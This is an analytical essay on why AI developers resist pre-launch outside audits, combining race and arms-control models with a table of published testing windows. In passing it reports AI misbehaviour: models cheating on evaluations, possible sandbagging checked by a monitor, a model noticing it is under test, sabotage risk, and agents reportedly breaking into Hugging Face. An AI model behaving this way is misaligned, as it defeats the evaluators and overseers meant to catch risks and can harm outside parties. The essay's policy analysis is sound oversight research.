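# Release schedules and developers' resistance to AI audits before launch

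## What a pre-launch audit asks of a developer, and why developers might resist

A pre-deployment audit is an outside party's assessment of an AI model, or of the company that built it, before the company releases the model. These audits concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Auditors try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether the developer's safeguards withstand a determined attack. An audit can be anything from a few days of testing through an ordinary programming interface to a months-long inspection of records and staff, though most so far have been closer to the former.

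A handful of organisations do this testing. METR, a nonprofit, studies how far models can carry out AI research and other long tasks on their own; Apollo Research looks for covert and deceptive behaviour; SecureBio specialises in biological risk. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed nine outside bodies that had tested one developer's models, each for particular risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put the field's dedicated workforce at only a few hundred people. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with these groups, amid doubts about the state of the science and the testers' independence.

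Nearly all of this testing is voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the two government institutes as voluntary, and *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that other large developers give UK AISI early access on the same basis. The accord that President Trump presented in September 2026 is also voluntary, and encourages AI companies to take on an outside auditor. Europe comes closest to a requirement. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to bring in independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones, and in return are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did. In most cases, then, the developer decides whether an audit happens, when it starts and what it covers, and has a large say in what the public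 hears about it.

### Access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort an evaluator's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time to use both.

Evaluators can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and often lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access shows them all of the model's internal states. Each increase in access improves the test. Sampling answers cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs, whereas further training can bring out harmful behaviour that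 would otherwise stay hidden. But greater access also reveals more about how the model is built. A skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone, and might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters with white-box access. Developers can lower these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or bringing evaluators on site.

Information means what the company knows and the public does not: what went into the training data, how the company will configure the deployed product, what it found in internal tests, and how its safeguards work. A developer can share a little of each, such as a list of topics it excluded from training, or a lot, such as the make-up of the whole dataset and the methods for curating it. The fuller version lets an evaluator check the company's claims, but it is also what a competitor would most like to copy.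 In one case, OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot build new tests, debug them and rerun failures. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models, but actual windows have often been much shorter. Longer windows tie up the developer's staff and may delay the release.

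Time and depth of access are partly interchangeable in an audit. Word probabilities give a tighter estimate from fewer samples, so a developer in a hurry could provide them instead of allowing more days. A developer more worried about its secrets could allow extra weeks of black-box testing. Testers commonly get little of either, with only black-box access for a few days. We therefore can't infer much from these limits alone about whether a developer is trying to avoid delay or protect its secrets.

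Fuller audits have the same ambiguity. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and they think the upper two levels are not yet achievable.

| Level | Duration | What the developer opens up | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning, an overview of safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
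| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, governance records, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal safety communications | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections of facilities | Several million dollars a year |

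Audits at higher levels take longer and require a company to reveal more. A company that accepts AAL-1 but resists AAL-2 may object to the months the audit takes or to sharing its logs. The fee is a less likely obstacle, at least for the largest developers.

### From contract to report

An audit begins with a contract that settles what the tests will cover, what the evaluator may see, who pays and who may publish. The evaluator also signs a non-disclosure agreement. Developers mostly negotiate these contracts case by case and keep them private. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its own, under which even the contract terms are confidential. Negotiation takes time, though it delays a launch only if the parties leave it late. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards partly to shorten it.

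The developer then gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey reply that it supplied early checkpoints of o3, a model released in 2025, and later the final launch candidates. Evaluators who test for biological and cyber risk may also get versions without the usual safeguards. The developer's exposure begins with this access, because a model that never refuses a request could help a malicious tester plan an attack, and people outside the company now know what an unreleased product can do.

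The tests come next, and they bring many technical problems. Brundage and colleagues mention interface bugs that appear only after hours of running, very low query limits, and model updates partway through testing that invalidate earlier results.

Whether testing holds up the launch depends on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the launch date. Evaluators who work on an early checkpoint do so while the developer is still finishing the model, and cost it no days. But the company may release something rather different from what they tested. If they wait for the final candidate, they test the right model at the worst moment, when the product is otherwise ready to ship and each further day of testing can be a day of delay. (The exception is where the developer's own last checks take just as long.)

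An audit's findings can add further delay. Government testers in the US and UK have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A fix changes the model, and a careful tester will want to test it again. This stage seems hard to schedule in advance, which is probably unwelcome to a company with a launch date.

The last step is the report. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, checking for accuracy and confidentiality, and its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public. This step need not delay the launch, since a report can come out at the same time or later, but it does determine what rivals, regulators and reporters learn.

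Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses its value if the developer trains its next model on them. Developers often decline to promise not to do this.

### What counts as resistance

Developers can resist an audit by refusing access, shortening or narrowing that access, or lobbying against rules that would require it. These forms of resistance may have different causes.

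Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has refused an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors, and know of no pre-deployment third-party testing of Chinese systems. But sometimes a government is the reason an audit didn't happen. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had said only organisations inside the US could use its Mythos 5.1 model. That month, according to The Indian Express, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

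A shortened audit is easier to spot, because evaluators often publish how much time they had. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A developer can also limit the question an audit addresses without changing the release schedule. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, it asked outside reviewers to examine its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. METR (2025) reviewed that method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The narrow scope may not have been a form of resistance. OpenAI's stated reason was that few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such experiments, and it changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. Writing on behalf of the large developers, the Frontier Model Forum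 said in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that its members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That principle is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge when an assessment should happen and how deep it should go.

Lobbying differs from the other forms of resistance because a company can welcome testers and still oppose a law that takes away its control over launch timing. It might also support such a law. Brundage and colleagues warn that when only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear costs that their rivals avoid, and a rule that binds everyone removes part of that disadvantage.

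### Delay, secrecy and the other explanations

The two main explanations given for why developers resist pre-launch audits are delay cost and confidentiality burden. Delay cost is the revenue a developer forgoes by launching later, plus the customers and standing it loses to rivals that launch first. Confidentiality burden is the risk that an audit will leak secrets, plus the work of preventing leaks. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) assert both in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. They say competition rewards quick deployment over careful evaluation and makes companies more guarded about their data and model designs. They do not measure either effect or say which is larger.

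Concerns about secrecy and delay should produce different patterns of resistance. If secrecy is the main concern, developers should resist less once someone can guarantee confidentiality. They should negotiate over how much access auditors get and worry less about how long the audit takes. They should also guard their training methods as closely after a launch as before it, since those methods stay valuable. If delay is the main concern, resistance should grow as reviews get longer and rivals get closer. Developers should then tolerate even intrusive audits that don't delay the launch, and object to shallow ones that do. They should also mind a rule less if it delays their competitors equally. A universal rule wouldn't ease concerns about secrecy in the same way, because it doesn't make leaks less likely.

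A recent agreement gives weak support to the idea that developers resist audits more because they fear delay than because they fear exposure. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI will let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with some of its internal resources, which can include source code, training data and unreleased checkpoints. Much of this work concerns training runs and monitoring over longer periods, so it need not delay any particular launch. A company that feared exposure above all would be unlikely to volunteer such access. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so the agreement is weak evidence of what it prefers.

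Another episode from the same autumn seems to point to secrecy. OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the two employees are right, an outsider cannot tell whether the company was protecting trade secrets or protecting itself from what evaluators might conclude.

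Fear of bad findings, rather than of leaked trade secrets, may explain developers' resistance. A written finding can reach the press, a regulator or a court, and California has already sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If this fear dominates, we would expect developers to let testers in but fight over publication. Guaranteeing that no trade secret leaks would not help much, because the finding itself would do the damage. OpenAI's right to approve publications fits both explanations equally well. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that an independent audit can also serve a company in court as proof that it took reasonable care.

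Developers may also dislike losing control over the launch decision. If this is their objection, they would accept a slow audit that only gave advice but resist a quick one that could block the launch. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback. So OpenAI can tolerate some delay when the request comes from inside. The group notes that details of when and why the committee used its power are lacking, so it is unclear how much delay OpenAI would tolerate.

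Developers might also resist because they are short of staff. Someone has to set up secure accounts, answer evaluators' questions and oversee the process, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may have no time for it. If this is the main obstacle, a dedicated liaison and standard contracts should help a lot. Evaluators are short of staff too. Brundage and colleagues write that they could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for an audit at the highest level tomorrow. Some audits would therefore not happen even if no developer resisted them.

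Charnock and colleagues argue that because companies often submit to outside assessment that no law requires, the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the risks to secrets and the strain on staff. I think this reasoning holds for the light audits that companies now choose, but it gives little support for deeper ones, which they have not chosen.

Developers may fear both delay and leaks, and guarding against leaks can itself cause delay, since screening evaluators, negotiating non-disclosure terms and building a secure test environment all take time. Which concern matters more probably depends on the kind of audit. A black-box test of a finished model reveals few secrets but may delay the launch, while a white-box inspection six months earlier reveals a great deal without delaying it.

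## What models of competition predict about delay and secrecy

Economists have long used formal models to study firms racing to release a new technology, and a few researchers have adapted these models to AI. Hardly any of them include an audit. But an audit is a precaution that takes time, and the models show when a developer will skip precautions even though it sees value in them.

### Racing and precautions

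*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much more the team values its own success than a rival's. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

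Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e, because who wins matters only if there is no disaster. But with n teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance when the safety level is µ/(en). This level, capped at 1, is the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone.

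With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five choose 0.4. More rivals and higher stakes both make each team less careful. Teams in this model give up safety purely to finish sooner, and secrecy can't be a reason to avoid precautions because precautions never reveal anything to a rival.

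Less intuitively, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety to stay in contention. The leader cuts safety when all capabilities are public and the runner-up is close behind. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no capabilities are known, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all are public. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and e are both low.

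On this account, publishing an audit report might make a close race more dangerous, because rivals can learn from it how capable a model is. Later models give reasons to doubt that. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up, with two states as the racers, but adds luck, so the state with the higher score only probably wins. It finds that public information is less risky than private information, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The exception is when small leads decide the race.

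Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar view of openness using a different model. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, whereas the two firms in this model watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back out of self-interest. At levels in between, either can happen. But if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, rivals can slow down together more easily when they know how advanced each other's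 internal models are, but a developer may badly want an auditor to keep that information secret.

Some models treat the expense of safety separately from the delay it causes. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer moves more slowly and at every step pays a fee that an unsafe developer avoids. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) added private regulators to this kind of race. A good regulator has some chance of catching an unsafe company, and then slows it to a fraction of the safe speed. Delay is therefore the penalty for unsafe development, and companies switch to developing safely if detection is reliable enough. The model relies on a government that can make every company hire a regulator. It also leaves out confidentiality, since a company loses nothing by letting the regulator look.

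### When launching later pays

All these races reward whoever finishes first, so each firm acts sooner than it would like for fear that the other will get in ahead of it. Economists call this preemption. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. If going first is worth more than going second, each firm tries to move slightly before the other, and the date moves forward until the leader's advantage is gone. But if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can delay until the date that is best for them jointly, despite their rivalry.

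Fudenberg and Tirole assume the technology is finished when the game begins, but *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) lets it improve for as long as a firm holds it back. Each of two firms launches once, and after both have launched, their profits depend on the gap in quality between their products. In some cases, the result is the usual race to be first. In others, one firm launches a weaker product early and has a temporary monopoly, while the other keeps developing and earns more over its lifetime. Waiting is more profitable when customers vary enough in how much they care about quality. The firms race to be first if early customers get locked in, imitation is slow, or customers all want much the same thing.

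An AI developer whose customers can easily switch to a better model risks less by launching late than one whose customers stay with whatever they adopt first. But holding a finished checkpoint for three weeks of testing doesn't improve it unless the audit finds problems that customers would pay to have fixed.

### When secrecy is the obstacle

A model from arms control has the opposite emphasis. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states spend so much on weapons when a deal to limit them could leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things, and a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may reveal how to attack it.

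In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another wants assurance that it won't. A deal must let the second state see enough that it would probably detect cheating, but not so much that it gains a decisive military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one.

The historical cases they examine fit this fairly well. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because, in their account, it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, the most successful arms agreement covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage without admitting inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections in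 the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little else.

Confidentiality-protecting tools are meant to address this problem by letting an outsider check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. If audits of AI developers work like arms inspections, such tools could make possible agreements that nobody would sign today. But Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing to carry out, and in their model an inspected state never falls behind while it waits for the result. The race models, in turn, leave out the secrets that precautions might expose. Comparing the harm from delay with the harm from exposed secrets would require a model that includes both.

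### Two firms and one audit

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers come from no market. Two firms share a market worth 100. If they launch together, each gets 50. If only one launches early, it gets 50 + D and the other gets 50 − D, so D is the competitive part of the delay cost. An audit delays a firm's launch. It also brings the firm a benefit b, such as customers' trust or early warning of a fault, and imposes a secrecy cost s. Each firm's payoff then depends on what both do:

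| | Rival skips the audit | Rival audits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm skips the audit | 50 | 50 + D |
| Firm audits | 50 − D + b − s | 50 + b − s |

If the rival skips the audit, the firm gets 50 − D + b − s by auditing and 50 by skipping, so it does better to audit only when b − s exceeds D. If the rival audits, the firm gets 50 + b − s by auditing and 50 + D by skipping, so the condition is the same. The firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do, because auditing sets the firm back by D in both cases, either by letting the rival launch first or by giving up its own head start.

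Let b = 4, s = 3 and D = 10. An audit is worth 1 to a firm after the secrecy cost, less than the 10 it would lose by launching later than its rival, so both firms skip the audit and get 50 each. If both had audited, each would have got 51. Now suppose a perfect confidentiality tool reduces s to 0. The audit is then worth 4, which is still less than 10, so both firms still skip it and get 50 each, although each would have got 54 if both had audited.

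Suppose D falls from 10 to 3 and nothing else changes. Both firms still skip the audit, because with the secrecy cost s it is worth only 1, which is less than D. If the tool removes s, the audit is worth 4, and both firms audit.

Confidentiality tools therefore change the firm's decision only when D lies between b − s and b. If D is lower, the firm audits even without them, and if D is higher, it skips the audit despite having them. A tool that removes only part of s changes the decision over a narrower range. If the tool lengthened the audit enough to raise D from 3 to 5, the firm would go back to skipping the audit.

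Equivalently, a firm audits only if b is larger than s + D. In each row below, b is 4 and the firm skips the audit at first.

| Secrecy cost s | Competitive loss D | If only s disappears | If only D disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | Skips | Audits |
| 3 | 3 | Audits | Audits |
| 6 | 1 | Audits | Skips |
| 6 | 10 | Skips | Skips |

When s and D are both 3, neither can be called the main reason for resistance, since the firm would audit if either were removed. A successful trial of a confidentiality tool would therefore not prove that delay was unimportant. When s is 6 and D is 10, the firm would still refuse to audit if only one were removed, so a policymaker would have to deal with both.

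The example treats a launch as a single event, but developers launch repeatedly, which makes the conclusion about large D less bleak. Suppose each firm audits at every launch for as long as the other does. With b = 4, s = 3 and D = 10, a firm that skips one audit gets 60 instead of 51 at that launch. Its rival then stops auditing too, so the firm gets 50 instead of 51 at every later launch. Continuing to audit is worthwhile only if the firm values each launch at least 90% as much as the one before. Without the secrecy cost s, skipping gains 6 once and loses 4 at every later launch, and the threshold falls to 60%. Removing s could therefore help both firms keep auditing even when D is larger than b, though each would need to see whether the other had audited and expect to be competing for some time. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar in their game, where the threat of racing later can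 lead firms to hold back now.

### If everyone has to wait

A rule that delays every launch by the same amount removes D from the decision, because a firm can no longer launch first by skipping the audit. Each firm compares 50 + b − s with 50 and accepts an audit whenever b exceeds s. With b = 4 and s = 3, both firms accept and get 51, even if D would have been 10 without the rule. If s were 6, they would not volunteer, and a regulator would have to compel them or find a way to protect their secrets.

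*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same logic to a model of three AI labs. Each lab's chance of winning a commercial prize depends on how many months before or after the others its AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. If all three labs reach that point a month later, their chances don't change. A lab that gets there a year before two tied rivals wins with probability 55% instead of 33%. By the same formula, a lab that gets there three months after them wins with probability of about 29%. These figures are only a rough guide to how a delayed launch would affect a lab's chances, because the model's dates are for reaching that capability, not for releasing a product.

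Equal delays cancel out partly because of the formula Gan chose. Among the standard formulas for such contests, only this one leaves the odds unchanged when every competitor shifts by the same amount. That assumption seems reasonable for a delay of a few weeks, but less safe for a long one, during which a new competitor might appear or customers might sign contracts for something else.

Even an equal delay costs firms money, because their revenue arrives later. In the example, if the wait cost each firm 2 and the audit was worth only 1 to them, the rule would leave both worse off and give both reason to lobby against it. Gan's calibration suggests that this shared cost is small compared with the competitive loss. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers its measure of accumulated catastrophic risk by 0.083, and 0.075 of this comes from the contest for the prize.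 When a rule binds all the labs together, a reduction of only 0.0025 justifies the month, which reflects just the cost of receiving money later. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the modelled labs would devote half their computing power to research, as the scenario required. The large competitive share follows mostly from that choice and does not measure what labs lose by waiting.

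The cancellation fails if the rule doesn't cover some rivals. Suppose it covers one of the two firms, with b = 4, s = 3 and D = 10. The covered firm has to wait and gets 41 after its audit, while its rival launches early and gets 60. The covered firm can't avoid D, so D no longer affects whether it accepts an audit during the wait. But D does give it a strong reason to oppose the rule, or to demand that the rule cover its rival too. Foreign developers are the obvious gap in a national rule. In Gan's test of partial restraint, one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three. Its rivals slow down only somewhat, and the risk of catastrophe falls only 27% as much as it would under a rule binding everyone.

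A rule can also cover every firm and still leave them free to race. President Trump's September accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and in Gan's model such an agreement leaves the incentive to hurry unchanged. When Gan makes every lab in the model devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but the labs respond by shifting more of their remaining computing power to speeding up research.

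Firms might also cheat. Anyone can see whether a company has launched a product during a waiting period, so a delay to public release is fairly easy to enforce. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the company has used the time to train a stronger model. A rule that also tried to equalise the pace of development would need inspections, which would bring back the loss of secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

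### What the models leave out

Both firms in the example have the same b, s and D, but in reality a leader and a laggard may have quite different values. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This was a stylised game rather than a real product launch, but it suggests that D may matter most to developers that are already behind.

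The benefit b counts only what the firm gains. If an audit prevents an attack on somebody else's computers, b leaves out most of that gain, so an audit that both firms rationally skip could still be well worth doing for society. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that does give weight to such gains. The lab can give defenders a new model before attackers get it, and it chooses the length of this head start by weighing the public benefit against what it loses by delaying.

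Fear of bad findings is also hard to fit in, because it lowers b, while a confidentiality tool removes only s. If testers finish testing an early checkpoint before the product is ready, D is zero and the secrecy cost is the only obstacle.

More work on these models cannot show which case is real, because the answer depends on the sizes of b, s and D. Market data can provide some evidence about D, but b and s are mostly private judgements inside companies. From outside, a developer that skips an audit when D is 10 looks the same as one that skips it when D is 3.

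## How long outside testers have had before launches

Developers keep their estimates of b, s and D private, but they and their evaluators sometimes publish how long a test lasted. A testing window starts when an evaluator first gets access to an unreleased model and ends when the evaluator finishes testing. Short black-box tests run just before a launch would suggest that developers resist audits mainly to avoid delay, and less to protect secrets.

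### The published windows

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected testing windows from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. An AI model did much of the research, with some spot checks and corrections afterwards. Anthropic's and METR's documents confirm the entries for UK AISI and Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6, and for METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. miclchen seems to misattribute a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5, crediting it to another paper when it appears in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

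The rows credited to miclchen in the table below are based on passages that miclchen quotes from the original documents. OpenAI makes the GPT and o-series models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time before launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before; access time not stated | miclchen, from the system card |
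| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen, from the technical report |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred | miclchen, from the system card |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen, from METR's report |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen, from METR's report |
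| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, from the system card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | miclchen, from the system card and METR's report |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
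| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo | Access from 24 January; length not stated | Anthropic |
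| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen, from the system card |

Apart from the vague entries for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the stated windows run from three working days to three weeks, all short of the EU Code's 20 business days. But developers often let outsiders test a model without publishing how long the testers had, so these cases may not be typical. The typical window could be shorter or longer, since a developer may prefer not to disclose a very short window, while an evaluator may be especially keen to mention one.

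### Whether windows have shrunk

Comparisons that start with GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't reliably show that testing time fell from months to days, because the known periods measure different things. OpenAI never stated how long any outside expert had GPT-4. For GPT-4o, red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) had access to successive versions from early March to late June 2024, and the launch came partway through. The two and a half months before launch are the period for the whole group, and any one person may have worked for only a few days. METR's six days with o1-preview are the time one organisation had access.

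The periods METR has had to test OpenAI's models are easier to compare with each other. They grew from 6 days for o1-preview to 7 for GPT-4.5 and about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5. The two figures for o3 may agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR then had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be only an incremental improvement on GPT-5.

UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week for both Opus models. UK AISI's window at Anthropic thus shrank for Opus 4.6, after windows at another developer had grown for a year, but neither series has enough points to establish a trend.

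A testing window of the same length may allow less testing than before, because more capable models need longer and harder tests. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. But AI models now do some of the checking. A monitor built on GPT-5 screened 385 of METR's test runs for cheating and flagged 27, of which METR's staff confirmed 14. Whether an evaluator can do more or less testing in a week than in 2024 probably depends on whether it already has suitable tests.

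### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

According to dates miclchen took from METR's report, OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had 17 working days from first access to preliminary results, counting both dates. Three more working days passed before the launch, but it is unclear whether METR still had access then.

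Besides running its standard tests, METR used the time to have an AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that this review helped it conclude such underperformance was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

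METR also estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR concluded that GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to survive independently of human control. It also considered whether the model could sabotage work inside an AI developer.

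Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better evaluation methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. Her statement is good evidence that richer access helps, but it doesn't show how much the extra time contributed. METR also got answers from OpenAI and improved its own methods in the same evaluation, and either might have mattered more than the extra days.

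### Two weeks that left little time for the final model

METR published a more detailed diary of its next OpenAI evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The diary shows that the official length of a testing window can be a poor guide to the work done in it.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets a version with visible reasoning and sends OpenAI its assurance questions |
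| 7 | METR receives another checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns of a possible bug and says METR should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a draft report |

METR collected its results after the warning on 12 November, except those it labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. It describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks, but only two days separated the warning from the draft. METR may have added results before publishing on 19 November. It could use the first checkpoint to prepare its tests and examine failed runs, but it had to gather most of the published evidence quickly.

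METR wanted to know whether the model would do better with Codex, OpenAI's own software for letting a model use tools, than with METR's. The model seemed to do worse with Codex, but METR couldn't complete an exact comparison during the assessment because infrastructure problems kept it from running both on the same set of tasks. More time might have allowed METR to fix that, though it doesn't claim so.

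METR also inspected only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and hopes to review the reasoning behind all its main results in future. The version that displayed reasoning lacked zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store an evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. METR may have used that version sparingly to keep its test questions out of future training data. If so, the test was limited by the evaluator's need for confidentiality, not the developer's.

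METR left out the question of sabotage inside AI developers, which it had considered for GPT-5. It said a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. A few more days with the same access would probably not have been enough.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then launched the model on Thursday 5 February. Even if its access lasted until the day before launch, Apollo had only eight working days with the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual window was shorter than the gap between first access and launch.

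Apollo's early tests found no egregious misalignment, meaning no case of the model flagrantly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, so its good behaviour reveals little about how it will act elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and that these would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

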